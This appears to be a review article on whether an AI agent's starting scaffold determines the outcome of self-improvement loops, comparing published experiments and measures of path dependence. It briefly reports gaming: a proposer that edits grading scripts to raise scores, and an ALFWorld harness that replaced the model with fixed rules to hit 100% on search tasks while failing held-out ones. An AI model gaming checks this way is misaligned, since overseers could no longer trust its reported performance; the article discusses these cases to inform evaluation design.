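# How an AI agent's starting scaffold affects the outcome of iterative self-improvement

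## What a starting harness is and what it means for a result to depend on it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands, read files, call tools and check its own work. This software is called the agent's harness, or scaffold. A harness consists mostly of code and text, so a language model can edit it. Researchers have built improvement loops that automate this editing. A model proposes a change to the harness, and the loop scores the changed version on a set of tasks and keeps the better versions for further editing. The weights of the model inside the agent stay fixed.

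Every self-improvement loop begins with an initial version of the harness, called the starting harness. It may be a few dozen lines of code that pass commands to a shell, or a coding agent that engineers have refined for years. How much the final result depends on this choice is still disputed. One view is that the starting harness largely determines the result. Another is that enough search makes up for a weak start. A third is that search mostly brings out capabilities the model already has, whichever harness it starts from.

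The dispute affects how to read the headline results, because a weak start leaves more to gain. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that their AIDE² system began with a pared-down agent and ended with one that matched or beat an agent their company had developed over two years. A large gain like this looks like evidence that a loop can outdo human engineers. But if almost any start would have led to the same final score, the size of the gain mostly measures how weak the start was. And if the editing model's training data included the missing parts, the loop may only have restored engineering that people had already done.

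### What a harness contains

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as the model's parameters plus a scaffold, and divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide it by what each part does during a task. One part manages the conversation history, a second decides what the agent does next and when it stops, a third turns the model's text into actions, and a fourth checks the work and sends failures back for repair.

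Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a code repository, and its harness only lets it run shell commands. The harness sends the model the bug report, then runs each command the model writes and adds the output to the conversation until the model signals that it has finished. If the conversation grows longer than the model can take in, the attempt fails. If the model stops without testing its fix, the harness won't catch any mistakes.

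Now suppose the same model gets a search policy, a memory and a verifier. The search policy keeps several candidate fixes and chooses which to work on next, so one bad early idea cannot use up the whole attempt. The memory stores a short note on each failure and adds it to later prompts. When the model signals that it has finished, the verifier runs the test suite and returns any errors. This second agent has the same weights as the first, but it can recover from mistakes that end the first agent's attempt.

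Measured differences between real harnesses can also be large. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, ran one DeepSeek model in three existing coding harnesses. Before any self-improvement loop had made edits, the model solved 20.9% of a set of banking tasks in OpenCode, 19.4% in Pi and 13.4% in Codex.

What counts as part of the harness is partly a matter of convention. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of underlying model. An experiment on starting harnesses has to hold that choice fixed, or a better score could come from a better model. The loop must also be unable to change the scripts that grade the tasks. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping these scripts in read-only storage, because a proposer that can edit the grader can raise the score without improving the agent.

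Xu and colleagues also divide the harness into a fixed framework and components a user can configure, such as instructions, skills and tool descriptions. Their loop edits only the components, so a run that begins in Codex cannot end in OpenCode. The starting harness therefore limits the possible results before the first edit. Path dependence, in which early states or choices constrain the versions a loop reaches later, can narrow them further. Anyone who reports that the start mattered should state how much of the code the loop was allowed to change.

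### The improvement loop, step by step

The notation below adapts that of *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Let M be the fixed model and h a harness. The score S(h, D) is M's average reward under h on a set of tasks D, where a solved task usually counts as 1 and a failed one as 0.

1. **Start.** The loop receives the starting harness h₀ and scores it on the search tasks, D_search. When researchers compare two starting harnesses, the difference in their scores before any editing is the starting gap.
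2. **Proposal.** At step t the proposer P, a model or agent, reads the history of earlier versions, scores and execution records. It then writes one or more changed versions, the candidates.
3. **Scoring.** M attempts tasks from D_search under each candidate.
4. **Acceptance.** A rule decides whether a candidate survives.
5. **Retention.** Many loops keep one incumbent, hₜ*, the best-scoring version so far, and usually edit it next. Others keep an archive Aₜ, a stock of versions from which later steps can branch.
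6. **Final selection.** When the budget B runs out, the loop returns a single version, ĥ.
7. **Held-out test.** Researchers score ĥ on D_test, a set of tasks that played no part in proposing or selecting changes. The result, E = S(ĥ, D_test), is the endpoint.

A run is one pass through all seven steps. Language model outputs vary between samples, so two runs from the same h₀ can end with different harnesses and different scores. The unit of replication is therefore the run. Testing one ĥ on a thousand more tasks measures that harness's score precisely but doesn't show where a second run would have ended.

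Choices at each step can make an endpoint look more or less dependent on the start. For the acceptance step, *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a loop that promotes an edit only if it passes a test against regressions. Xu and colleagues use a stricter rule that requires the score on a confirmation batch to rise and the execution records to link the improvement to the edit. Under that rule, their loop accepted no edits in five of twelve pairings of harness and benchmark and returned the starting harness unchanged, so the endpoint in those cases depended completely on the start.

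Retention also matters, because a loop that keeps a single incumbent builds all later versions on whichever edit won last, while an archive lets the loop return to a branch it had passed over. An archive should therefore reduce the influence of early choices, though experiments would need to test this. *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is an intermediate design. It keeps one incumbent harness but also bases some of each round's proposals on a runner-up, so that useful parts of a losing candidate survive for another round.

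The reported gain can vary severalfold depending on the rule for choosing which round's harness counts as the final one. In one run in *HarnessX* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.4 reached 63.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, after three rounds of editing, but fell to 50.9% by the fifth and last round. The gain over the unedited harness is 18.2 points if the best round is chosen and 5.4 if the last is. Results from two starting harnesses are therefore comparable only if the same selection rule applies to both.

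Held-out tasks are necessary because a loop can fit its harness to the search tasks. Ding and colleagues give an extreme case from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Their loop expanded the harness of a very small model from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100% on the search tasks. The finished harness never called the model, because the proposer had replaced it with fixed rules and a table of where objects tend to be. Their selection rule can return the starting harness, h₀, so the score on the search tasks cannot end below the starting score. The held-out score can, and in five of their settings the selected harness did worse than h₀ on held-out tasks.

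### Three things that papers call the starting point

"Starting point" can mean the harness being edited, the task solution being edited, or the agent doing the editing. Findings about one may not hold for the others.

Many systems search for the best answer to a single problem, such as how to pack 26 circles into a square. In the circle example, the loop rewrites the program that packs the circles, whose first version we call x₀. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) studies starts of this kind by varying the initial population of solutions on five tasks. It uses the word "harness" for the search procedure that picks earlier solutions and prompts a model to improve them. Its conclusion that good early solutions lead to better final ones is therefore about x₀.

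It carries over to h₀ only by an imperfect analogy. A poor packing program leaves the agent's tools, memory and checks as good as they were, whereas a poor harness affects every task the agent attempts. A solution to one problem is also judged by the best value anyone finds, while a harness has to do well on average over many tasks, including ones the loop never touched. Much of the evidence on starting points concerns x₀, so it is necessary to check which object each study varied.

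Some systems contain both a program and a harness. The system from Ma and colleagues carries an incumbent version of each from round to round, and also trains the proposer's weights during the search. Giving that system a better first program and giving it a better first harness would be separate experiments.

The editing agent is a starting point too, since the proposer P has its own model and harness. Srikanth and colleagues use separate symbols for the initial agent, the task's existing code and the agent that rewrites the initial agent, and in one test they vary only the rewriting agent. This separation is impossible in designs such as *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), where the same agent solves the tasks and edits the harness, and runs on that harness in both roles. A weak starting harness could then make the agent worse both at the tasks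 and at repairing itself. If two such runs end at different scores, the scores alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

The overlap is easy to miss when it is only partial. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the editing agent works independently of the agent it edits, but both use the same framework. Switching from OpenCode to Codex therefore changes both the starting harness and part of the editor's tooling.

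### Three measures of dependence

Suppose researchers run the same loop, with the same M and P, several times from a strong starting harness and several times from a weak one. Let E_s(B) and E_w(B) be the average endpoints of the strong-start and weak-start runs at budget B. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how much the starting harness mattered.

The most direct measure is the difference in endpoints at a fixed budget, Δ(B) = E_s(B) − E_w(B), in points of score. Someone who plans to use the finished harness needs to know this difference.

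A second measure is the share of the starting gap that remains, ρ(B) = Δ(B) / Δ(0), where Δ(0) is the starting gap on the same held-out tasks. A value of 1 means both starts gained equally, and 0 means the weak start caught up. Values above 1 mean the gap widened, and negative values mean the weak start overtook the strong one.

The third measure is T(c), the number of steps needed to reach a set score c. Seong and colleagues propose it, along with the pass rate after a fixed number of iterations, for comparing loop designs, and it works equally well for comparing starting harnesses. To compute T(c) on held-out tasks, researchers have to test the incumbent at intermediate steps and keep those scores hidden from the proposer and the selection rule.

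Here is an invented example. The table gives average held-out scores of the incumbent for two starting harnesses.

| Step | Strong start | Weak start | Difference Δ | Share of starting gap ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 7% |
| 40 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0% |

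With a budget of 40 steps, both starts reach the same endpoint but at different speeds: the strong start reaches 0.70 at step 10 and the weak one at step 30. A team that ran only ten steps would correctly report that 40% of the starting gap remained. The claim that "the start does not matter" is therefore incomplete without a measure and a budget.

Two pairs of starts can also end with similar differences but keep very different shares of their original gaps. At step 30, the starts in the table are 2 points apart, which is 7% of their original gap. Another pair might begin 4 points apart and end 3 points apart, keeping 75% of its gap.

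*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparisons under matched budgets, but equal numbers of steps may not provide them. Shah and Kathrotia note that the tokens an agent uses per solved task can differ tenfold between harnesses, so forty steps from an elaborate starting harness could use far more tokens than forty steps from a bare one.

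All three measures compare scores, so they can miss path dependence in the code. Two runs may both reach 0.72 with different harnesses, one built around a search policy and the other around a verifier. Equal final scores show that the start made no difference to performance on those tasks at that budget. But the loop may have produced versions from one start that it would never have produced from the other.

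Xu and colleagues applied the same loop, model and budget cap to three starting harnesses, so their results can be used to calculate how much of each starting gap remained. Averaged over four benchmarks, held-out scores rose from 41.8% to 47.5% for OpenCode, from 40.9% to 44.1% for Codex and from 45.5% to 49.7% for Pi. Pi's lead over OpenCode shrank from 3.7 points to 2.1, so 58% of that gap remained. Its lead over Codex grew from 4.6 points to 5.6, or 123% of the original. The gap between OpenCode and Codex grew from 0.9 points to 3.5, or about 390% of the original, a percentage that is so large mainly because the initial gap was small. These figures illustrate the calculation but don't settle whether starting gaps close, because there is only one score per pairing of harness and benchmark, and the editor's framework changed along with the starting harness.

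## The case that the start largely fixes the end

The starting harness could largely fix the result even if editing helps, since two harnesses may both improve a great deal and still finish in the order in which they began. There are three plausible reasons why search would preserve early differences. A proposer mostly edits the harness it receives, so parts that are missing at the start tend to stay missing. Early scores determine which kinds of change the proposer tries again, even though those scores are noisy. When an agent edits its own harness, a better starting harness also makes the agent better at editing.

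These mechanisms should produce different results. If only local editing is at work, the gap should close slowly or stop closing, so ρ, the share of the starting gap that remains, should fall but stay above zero. If noisy early scores steer the search, runs from the same starting harness should end far apart. If better agents edit better, the stronger start should gain more at every step, and ρ should rise above 1.

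### Edits build on what is already there

The file format in Ma and colleagues' system makes edits local. The proposer submits only the harness fields it is changing, and the loop copies the rest from the parent version. One proposal can add at most three tools, two skills (written procedures for the agent to follow) and two pieces of middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps).

The proposer was free to change the model's sampling settings, the step limit and the thresholds for restarting a stalled attempt. After twenty rounds of this editing, two harnesses, one for packing circles and one for a problem in number theory, still had the starting values for all of them.

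Early additions lasted too. In the circle-packing run, the first edit the loop accepted was a tool that checks whether circles overlap. Five rounds later the proposer added instructions to run this tool before every scoring attempt, and the final harness contained both. The proposer also wrote a rule that the agent should, by default, first refine the existing packing program and try at most one structurally different alternative. The harness's score rose when the loop accepted this rule, but the rule also made the agent less likely to switch to another kind of program.

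Persistence of this kind doesn't show that a different start would have led to a different score, since a setting may survive because it was already good enough. Researchers have to vary the start to find out. Sakarvadia and colleagues varied the first solutions to a problem, but not the harness.

They began by asking whether it pays to build on earlier attempts at all. They made twelve search procedures by combining four ways of prompting a model to change earlier solutions with three ways of choosing which solutions to show it. Each procedure keeps a population of the fifteen best solutions so far. The five tasks were:

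- cutting the cost of moving data between cloud providers
- scheduling jobs with deadlines on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back
- packing 26 circles into a square
- finding a short route through 100 cities
- writing a prompt that helps a small model solve school mathematics problems

The baseline was parallel sampling, in which the model rewrites the same initial solution many times without seeing the results. Both methods started from the same solution and had the same number of tokens, between 150,000 and 2 million depending on the task. On every task, several of the twelve sequential procedures beat parallel sampling, but they were not always the same ones. Parallel sampling usually did worse than the sequential procedures on the 100-city route and better on circle packing. Whether building on earlier attempts helps therefore depends on how good those attempts are.

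A loss of variety may explain why sequential runs can fail. Sakarvadia and colleagues converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and defined diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs. Sequential runs produced less diverse solutions than parallel sampling, and their diversity fell as the run went on, plausibly because the prompt fills up with variations on one idea and the model responds with more of them.

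Lost diversity doesn't seem to fully explain why runs that begin badly fail to recover. The researchers tried five rules for rejecting solutions that were too close to ones already in the population. The rules generally raised diversity but didn't reliably raise scores. On circle packing, all five lowered the average best score, from 2.44 to between 2.04 and 2.34, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. On the cloud-transfer task, even the best-scoring runs lost diversity over time. Losing diversity seems to do harm mainly when the search has settled on a poor idea.

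Sakarvadia and colleagues found across 75 runs that the median score of a run's first fifteen solutions could predict the run's best score. This is weaker evidence that the start largely fixes the end than it may seem. All the runs on a task began from the same initial solution, so the differences in early scores came from the search procedure and from chance. A procedure that suits a task will tend to do well both early and late, which would produce the same correlation even if early solutions had no influence on later ones.

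Their next experiment addresses this problem by deliberately changing the early solutions. They used part of the token budget for parallel sampling, filtered out near-copies, and gave the fifteen best remaining solutions to a sequential procedure, which used the rest. Averaged over the twelve procedures, this two-stage method beat both purely sequential and purely parallel search with the same total budget, as long as enough of it remained for the sequential stage. When the researchers made the starting populations much more diverse, the results were worse because the solutions in those populations scored lower on average.

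They then applied the idea to three published search systems: ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything. Each system started either from the original solution or from the best solution of a parallel first stage, again with equal total budgets. Starting from the first-stage solution improved final scores on all five tasks, by 2% to 21%.

This is good evidence that the quality of early solutions affects the endpoint at a fixed budget, but it has some weaknesses. The 72 runs of the simple procedures on each task cover twelve procedures under six conditions, with one run per combination, so the reported uncertainty describes variation between procedures, not between repeats. The researchers also set the rule for ending the parallel stage partly by looking at score curves from the same tasks, though the rule worked in most cases when they changed the model.

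The result is also evidence against the view that the start largely fixes the end. The same model found the better starting solutions through search, within the same budget, so a period of broad sampling was enough to escape the solution that the researchers supplied at the outset. Refining too soon did the harm. The equivalent for harnesses would be to draft many different versions from h₀ before refining any of them. That would take more compute than it does for a packing program, because scoring each harness means running the agent on a whole batch of tasks.

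### Two starting programs, one run each

Ma and colleagues compared two starting points more directly, again for programs rather than harnesses. They used a problem in mathematical analysis, the second autocorrelation inequality, in which a program constructs a function and a higher score is better. Two rival systems had scored about 0.947 on it and their own system 0.934. Both rivals had started from a much better, hand-designed program, so Ma and colleagues ran their system from the default program and from a stronger program released with one of the rivals.

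Over 15 rounds, the default starting program improved from 0.896 to 0.922 and the stronger one from 0.909 to 0.930. The paper reports that the gap narrowed from 0.013 to 0.007, leaving about 54% of it. The stronger program's initial lead was worth at most three rounds of improvement, since the run from the default program had passed 0.909 by round 3. The paper concludes that the final score still depends on the initial program.

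Each of these curves shows only one run, which is too few to support that conclusion. Another run in the same paper started from the default program and ended at 0.934 after 20 rounds, higher than the 0.930 that the stronger program reached after 15. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the five extra rounds more than made up for the weaker start or whether two runs from the same program can differ by more than 0.007.

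The size of the starting gap is also uncertain. The default program scores 0.856 in the paper's main results, but the curve starts at 0.896. The higher figure matches what the system reached with its unedited starting harness, so the curve may begin after some search had already happened. Measured from 0.856, the starting gap is 0.053, and only about 13% of it remained at round 15.

The stronger program also does not account for most of the gap to the rival systems. It raised the score at round 15 by 0.008 to 0.930, still well short of their 0.947.

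Ma and colleagues also started a run from a rival's finished program, which scored 0.941, and reached 0.948. With the starting harness left unedited, search from that program reached only 0.942, so editing the harness helped even there. The three runs ranked in the same order at the end as at the start. But the run from the rival's program was certain to finish first, because the loop always keeps its best program and 0.941 was already higher than the other two endpoints.

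Harnesses have no such guarantee on held-out tasks, where Ding and colleagues found that the selected version can do worse than h₀. A strong starting harness could therefore lose its lead in a way that a strong packing program cannot, so experiments on programs may overstate how much a good start helps a harness.

### One noisy result can close off a useful direction

Early scores can also shape a run by changing what the proposer tries next. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VHarness-SRSI*, using harnesses for answering questions about videos. The harness chooses frames from a video and passes them to a fixed-weight vision-language model, which answers the question. A proposer built on Claude Opus 5 rewrites the harness, and the loop scores each version on 450 questions from the Video-MME benchmark, holding out the other 2,250.

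In two runs with the same setting, the proposer tested a version that used more frames. In one run, the new version answered ten more of the 450 questions correctly than the incumbent, and the proposer went on raising the number of frames. In the other, it answered ten fewer correctly, and the proposer wrote in its memory that the frame count was "MINED OUT". No later incumbent in that run used more than 16 frames. Lin and colleagues call this the early-experience trap.

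The loop archives every version, so the code for the rejected idea was still available. The proposer avoided the idea because of the note in memory.

A difference of ten questions in 450 is about two percentage points, and early differences of that size are weak evidence that one version is better. Lin and colleagues estimate that in the first ten rounds, only 8% of the variation in measured differences reflected real differences between versions. New ideas also start about one point behind, because the loop chose the current version for its high score, which was partly luck.

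The proposer nevertheless built on about 77% of the versions that beat the incumbent but only 8% of those that tied or lost. Of the abandoned versions that the researchers tested on held-out questions, 37% did better than the incumbent. Retesting versions that lost narrowly would be more sensible, since a version that scores slightly below the incumbent has roughly an even chance of being better.

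In six of the twelve runs that evolved only the part of the harness that chooses frames, the incumbent never moved far beyond 16 frames. Runs that stayed near 16 averaged 64.9% on held-out questions, compared with 67.6% for runs that expanded the number of frames. Lin and colleagues built a simple model of the proposer's behaviour, which predicts that a run will fail to expand the number of frames 54% of the time, close to the six in twelve they observed.

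The 2.7-point difference may overstate the harm of staying small. The researchers did not assign runs to expand or to stay small, so the two groups could differ in other ways. A run that had already found a good method for picking frames would benefit more from extra frames, so its first trial of them would be more likely to succeed. A cleaner experiment would take runs in which the first trial failed and make a random half try again.

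The trap is clear evidence of path dependence, but the two runs that best illustrate it had the same setting and still diverged. If a chance result in the first few rounds can set the course of a run, the starting harness does not fix the endpoint on its own. Runs from the same harness should then reach different endpoints, and that variation makes a real difference between two starting harnesses harder to detect.

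The starting harness can still matter because the loop doesn't have to discover mechanisms that are already there. If the harness doesn't already examine many frames, adding that mechanism depends on a lucky first test. The disadvantage grows when several useful mechanisms are missing. Suppose a weak harness lacks three, and each has the 54% chance of being lost that Lin and colleagues calculated for frame count. If the three outcomes are independent, the loop will find and keep all three in only about 10% of runs (0.46³). A loop that starts with all three only has to avoid removing them.

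This is probably the best argument that a start can have lasting effects on a harness. If it is right, runs from weak starts should end lower on average and vary more from one run to the next. The one direct check so far is evidence against it. Lin and colleagues started a run from a stronger, hand-designed harness, and it ended within the range of runs from simple ones.

### When the agent is its own editor

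Local editing and noisy early results can preserve a gap between agents that start with better and worse scaffolds, but they give little reason to expect the gap to grow. For it to grow, better agents must also make better edits. This could happen when an agent edits its own harness, because each improvement to its tools may also help it write the next version.

Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) tested part of this idea in *SelfSearch*. Their agent rewrites its own instructions, tools and code over ten generations, with each new version doing the next round of editing. During the search, it sees no benchmark tasks or scores, only records of earlier attempts to modify itself. The search follows two parallel lines of descent, one with instructions to look for missing abilities and the other with instructions to get better at changing course when an action fails. The researchers test the final version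 from each line.

No score filters out bad changes, so the agent has to catch them with its own checks. Its skill as an editor should therefore matter more than it would in a loop that tests every candidate and rejects the failures. However, the agent uses a stronger model to edit itself than to solve benchmark tasks, and a strong model may edit well even with poor tools, which would reduce the effect of the starting scaffold.

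Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of a better editor by repeating the search with the initial agent doing all the editing, while its changes still accumulated from one generation to the next. A separate test kept the evolving editor but removed the records of earlier attempts. The researchers scored the final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which gives 240 results for each pair of lines. The table converts their percentages into numbers of successes and doubles the starting agent's 120 results for comparison.

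| Condition | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 180 (75.0%) | 196 (81.7%) |
| Ten generations, initial agent does all the editing | 179 (74.6%) | 201 (83.8%) |
| Ten generations, no records of earlier attempts | 178 (74.2%) | 201 (83.8%) |
| Ten generations, full method | 183 (76.2%) | 208 (86.7%) |

Freezing the editor lowered scores by 1.7 points with the GPT models and 2.9 with the DeepSeek models, which is four and seven task results out of 240. If all the results were independent, the standard error of each difference would be between three and four points, larger than either drop. Using the same tasks in every condition makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that. But each condition had only one search per family of models, so nobody knows how much the outcome would change if the search ran again. With the GPT models, one of the two lines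 did slightly better with the editor frozen, at 75.8% against 75.0%.

The choice of benchmark may also have hidden an effect of freezing the editor. With the GPT models, the full method gained little on SWE-bench Verified, so freezing the editor had little gain to remove. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, one of the evolved GPT agents improved from 43.8% to 55.1%, so freezing the editor there would have been a more sensitive test.

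The agents built tools that could help them modify themselves. In the first five generations, the GPT agents mostly added general abilities such as exact text replacement and viewing part of a file. From the sixth onward, many additions helped them read the long records of earlier attempts, including a structured reader, filters, and links between each tool call and its result. These later tools could make an agent better at modifying itself while doing very little for its ability to fix bugs in other people's code. If so, the agents' ability to modify themselves may have improved more than the benchmark scores reflect.

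Do effects of two or three points support strong compounding? A small model helps to answer this. Let qₜ be the agent's score after generation t, and suppose the next generation gains a + b·qₜ. The number b measures how much a better agent improves its own editing. The gap between two starting harnesses then grows by a factor of (1 + b) per generation, and by (1 + b)¹⁰ over ten. If the initial agent does all the editing, each generation gains the same amount, a + b·q₀. The total gain with an evolving editor, divided by the total gain with a frozen one, is therefore

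((1 + b)¹⁰ − 1) / 10b.

With the DeepSeek models, the full method gained 12 task results over the starting agent, 2.4 times the 5 gained with the frozen editor. That ratio gives a b of about 0.18, at which a starting gap would grow more than fivefold in ten generations. Taken literally, the 2.9 points lost by freezing the editor would indicate strong compounding, because the full method gained only 5 points in total.

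But a few different results could change this estimate greatly, so the data are compatible with both strong compounding and none. If the frozen editor had three more successes among its 240 results and the full method had three fewer, their gains would have been 8 and 9. The same calculation would then give a b of about 0.03, and the gap would grow by only about 30%. With the GPT models, the frozen editor finished with one fewer success than the starting agent, so the ratio is meaningless.

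Testing agents from intermediate generations would be more informative than testing only the endpoints. If improvements in editing compound, the gap between the evolving and the frozen editor should start small and widen at an increasing rate. Yang and colleagues kept every version of the agent from the full search, so half of the agents needed for this test already exist.

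## The case that search makes up for a weak start

Search can make up for a weak start only if the best harnesses can be reached from both the weak start and the strong one, and the loop can find them before its budget runs out. One argument that search can make up the difference is that a fixed model limits how good any harness can be, so runs from different starts approach the same limit. Another is that a loop that keeps its old versions can reverse an early choice that turned out badly.

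### A ceiling that different starts share

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, put the ceiling argument into mathematical form. An agent revises a draft z in rounds, and V(z) is the draft's quality. Suppose that round t raises expected quality by at least some positive amount ηₜ, and that quality can never exceed a value B. All the gains together must then fit between the quality of the first draft and B:

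Σ ηₜ ≤ B − V(z₀)

An endless series of positive gains can have a finite total only if the gains shrink towards zero, so improvement has to slow down.

Two added assumptions extend this to an agent whose harness can change. The first is that rewriting the harness can enlarge the range of results the agent can reach, even though the model's weights W stay fixed. The second is that the weights set a ceiling, V*(W), which no result can exceed under any harness the model can construct. Under these assumptions, the agent must level off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise that ceiling.

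The ceiling V*(W) does not depend on the starting harness. Two runs that use the same model and can reach the same harnesses have the same ceiling, so the one with the weaker start has more room to improve.

But two runs with the same ceiling can still level off at different scores. Suppose the ceiling is 0.90 and each round's gain is half the previous one. A strong start at 0.60 that first gains 0.05 levels off at 0.70, while a weak start at 0.30 that first gains 0.08 levels off at 0.46. Both runs satisfy the proposition, but the gap between them shrinks only from 0.30 to 0.24.

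For a weak start to catch up, the loop must also be able to keep finding improvements. Suppose that each proposal has at least a probability p of raising quality by at least δ, and that the loop keeps these improvements and never accepts a change for the worse. The weaker harness then needs at most about Δ(0)/δ improvements to reach the stronger one's starting score, where Δ(0) is the starting gap, and each improvement takes at most 1/p proposals on average. With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, closing a gap of 0.30 takes at most 150 proposals on average. Under these conditions, a weak start delays the final result but doesn't lower it.

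The conditions can fail when two components help only in combination. A verifier that finds errors is of little use if the harness cannot send them back to the model, and a repair step has nothing to repair unless a verifier finds errors. Adding either one alone uses tokens without improving results, so a loop that accepts only improvements would reject whichever it tried first. If the starting harness already contains one, the loop only has to add the other.

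Different starts can also have different ceilings. Xu and colleagues' loop, for example, cannot edit the framework it starts in, so its ceiling may differ between OpenCode and Codex. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that when several agents share a model but have different harnesses, choosing the best of their answers reaches the highest of their individual ceilings and no higher. By the same reasoning, someone who doesn't know which framework has the highest ceiling could run the loop from each and keep the best result.

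The ceiling may depend on the proposer as well as the model inside the agent. In Ding and colleagues' household-task experiment, the finished harness solved every search task without calling its model, so the model's weights did not limit the score. Two runs with the same proposer could still share a ceiling, but that ceiling would not be V*(W).

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues present both assumptions as hypotheses. They propose, but have not run, an experiment that holds the model fixed and varies only the harness. In their own data, agents revised patches for 55 software issues, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. They point out that the issues still unsolved in later rounds were also fewer and harder, so a curve that levels off is weak evidence that a run can't improve further.

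### Keeping weaker versions available

A loop with an archive can find components that help only in combination, because it can keep a version that has the first component and add the second later. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this principle. Its archive starts with one simple coding agent, which has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from the archive, the parent modifies its own code, and the new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

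An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score α and falls with n, the number of working agents already made from it. The chance is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. Any agent that fails some tasks has some chance of being selected.

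The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A loop that accepted only improvements would have discarded them and never produced their descendants, including the best agent.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three variants. They also used Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages.

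| Which agent the system modifies | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Any agent in the archive, but the initial agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The variant that always modifies the best agent is closest to a loop with a single incumbent. It finished 10.3 points behind the full system on SWE-bench Verified and 8 points behind on Polyglot. The difference is probably not just luck, at least on Polyglot, where the variant scored 30.0%. Three runs of the full system on that benchmark averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so 30.0% would be unusually low for it.

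These scores overstate the gains because the same tasks also guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks rather than 38.0%, while the initial agent stayed at about 14%. Just under a third of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the 50 tasks used in the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench run provides a cleaner test, because Polyglot played no part in its development. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's score.

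The compared runs also had different budgets. A full run on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000, while the variant that always modified the latest agent and the one with a fixed editor cost about $10,000 each.

The fixed-editor result also supports the idea that better agents make better edits. Leaving all the editing to the initial agent lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by 11 points, much more than the two or three points in Yang and colleagues' experiment. If the effect is real, a weak agent can become a better editor as it improves, but a strong agent would have that advantage from the start. Zhang and colleagues used only one initial agent, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

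Lin and colleagues tested different ways of choosing parents on their video-question harnesses and found little benefit from using old versions more often. They gave the proposer a list of suggested parents chosen by one of three rules, and ran each rule three times. Held-out scores averaged 66.9% when the rule suggested only the incumbent, 67.2% when it balanced high scores against unexplored branches, and 67.4% when it chose randomly from the archive. These averages were close even though the share of new versions built on the incumbent fell from 47% under the first rule to 8% under random choice. Runs without suggestions averaged 65.7%, and the ranges for all four conditions overlapped.

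Lin and colleagues' explanation is that choosing a different parent doesn't make the next comparison less noisy. The early-experience trap may also contribute, since a note in the proposer's memory can rule out an idea whichever parent is chosen. Zhang and colleagues' system decides what to change from the parent's own code and logs, so a failed attempt elsewhere in the archive cannot rule out an idea. Keeping old code available may therefore help only if the proposer also retries old ideas. However, all of Lin and colleagues' runs kept an archive, so they did not test what happens without one.

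### Why researchers choose minimal starts

Zhang and colleagues made their initial agent simple so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. When a loop starts with almost nothing, the loop must have added any component that appears later, such as a verifier. With a more elaborate start, a good final score might be due more to the original engineers' work than to the search.

Starting with a minimal scaffold makes it easier to attribute gains to the self-improvement loop. It also tends to produce large gains, because the first missing parts are often the easiest to add. But an experiment that uses only a minimal scaffold cannot show whether a better one would have led to a better result.

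*Self-Harness* reports such gains when a model edits the harness it runs on, without help from a stronger model. The loop groups failed attempts by cause, and the model then proposes small changes. Three models started with the same minimal harness on three benchmarks, and scores rose in all nine combinations. Overall gains were 3.5 to 22.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10.3 to 40.6 points on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. The table shows the results on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

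| Model | Tasks whose records inform the proposals | Tasks whose records the proposer never sees |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

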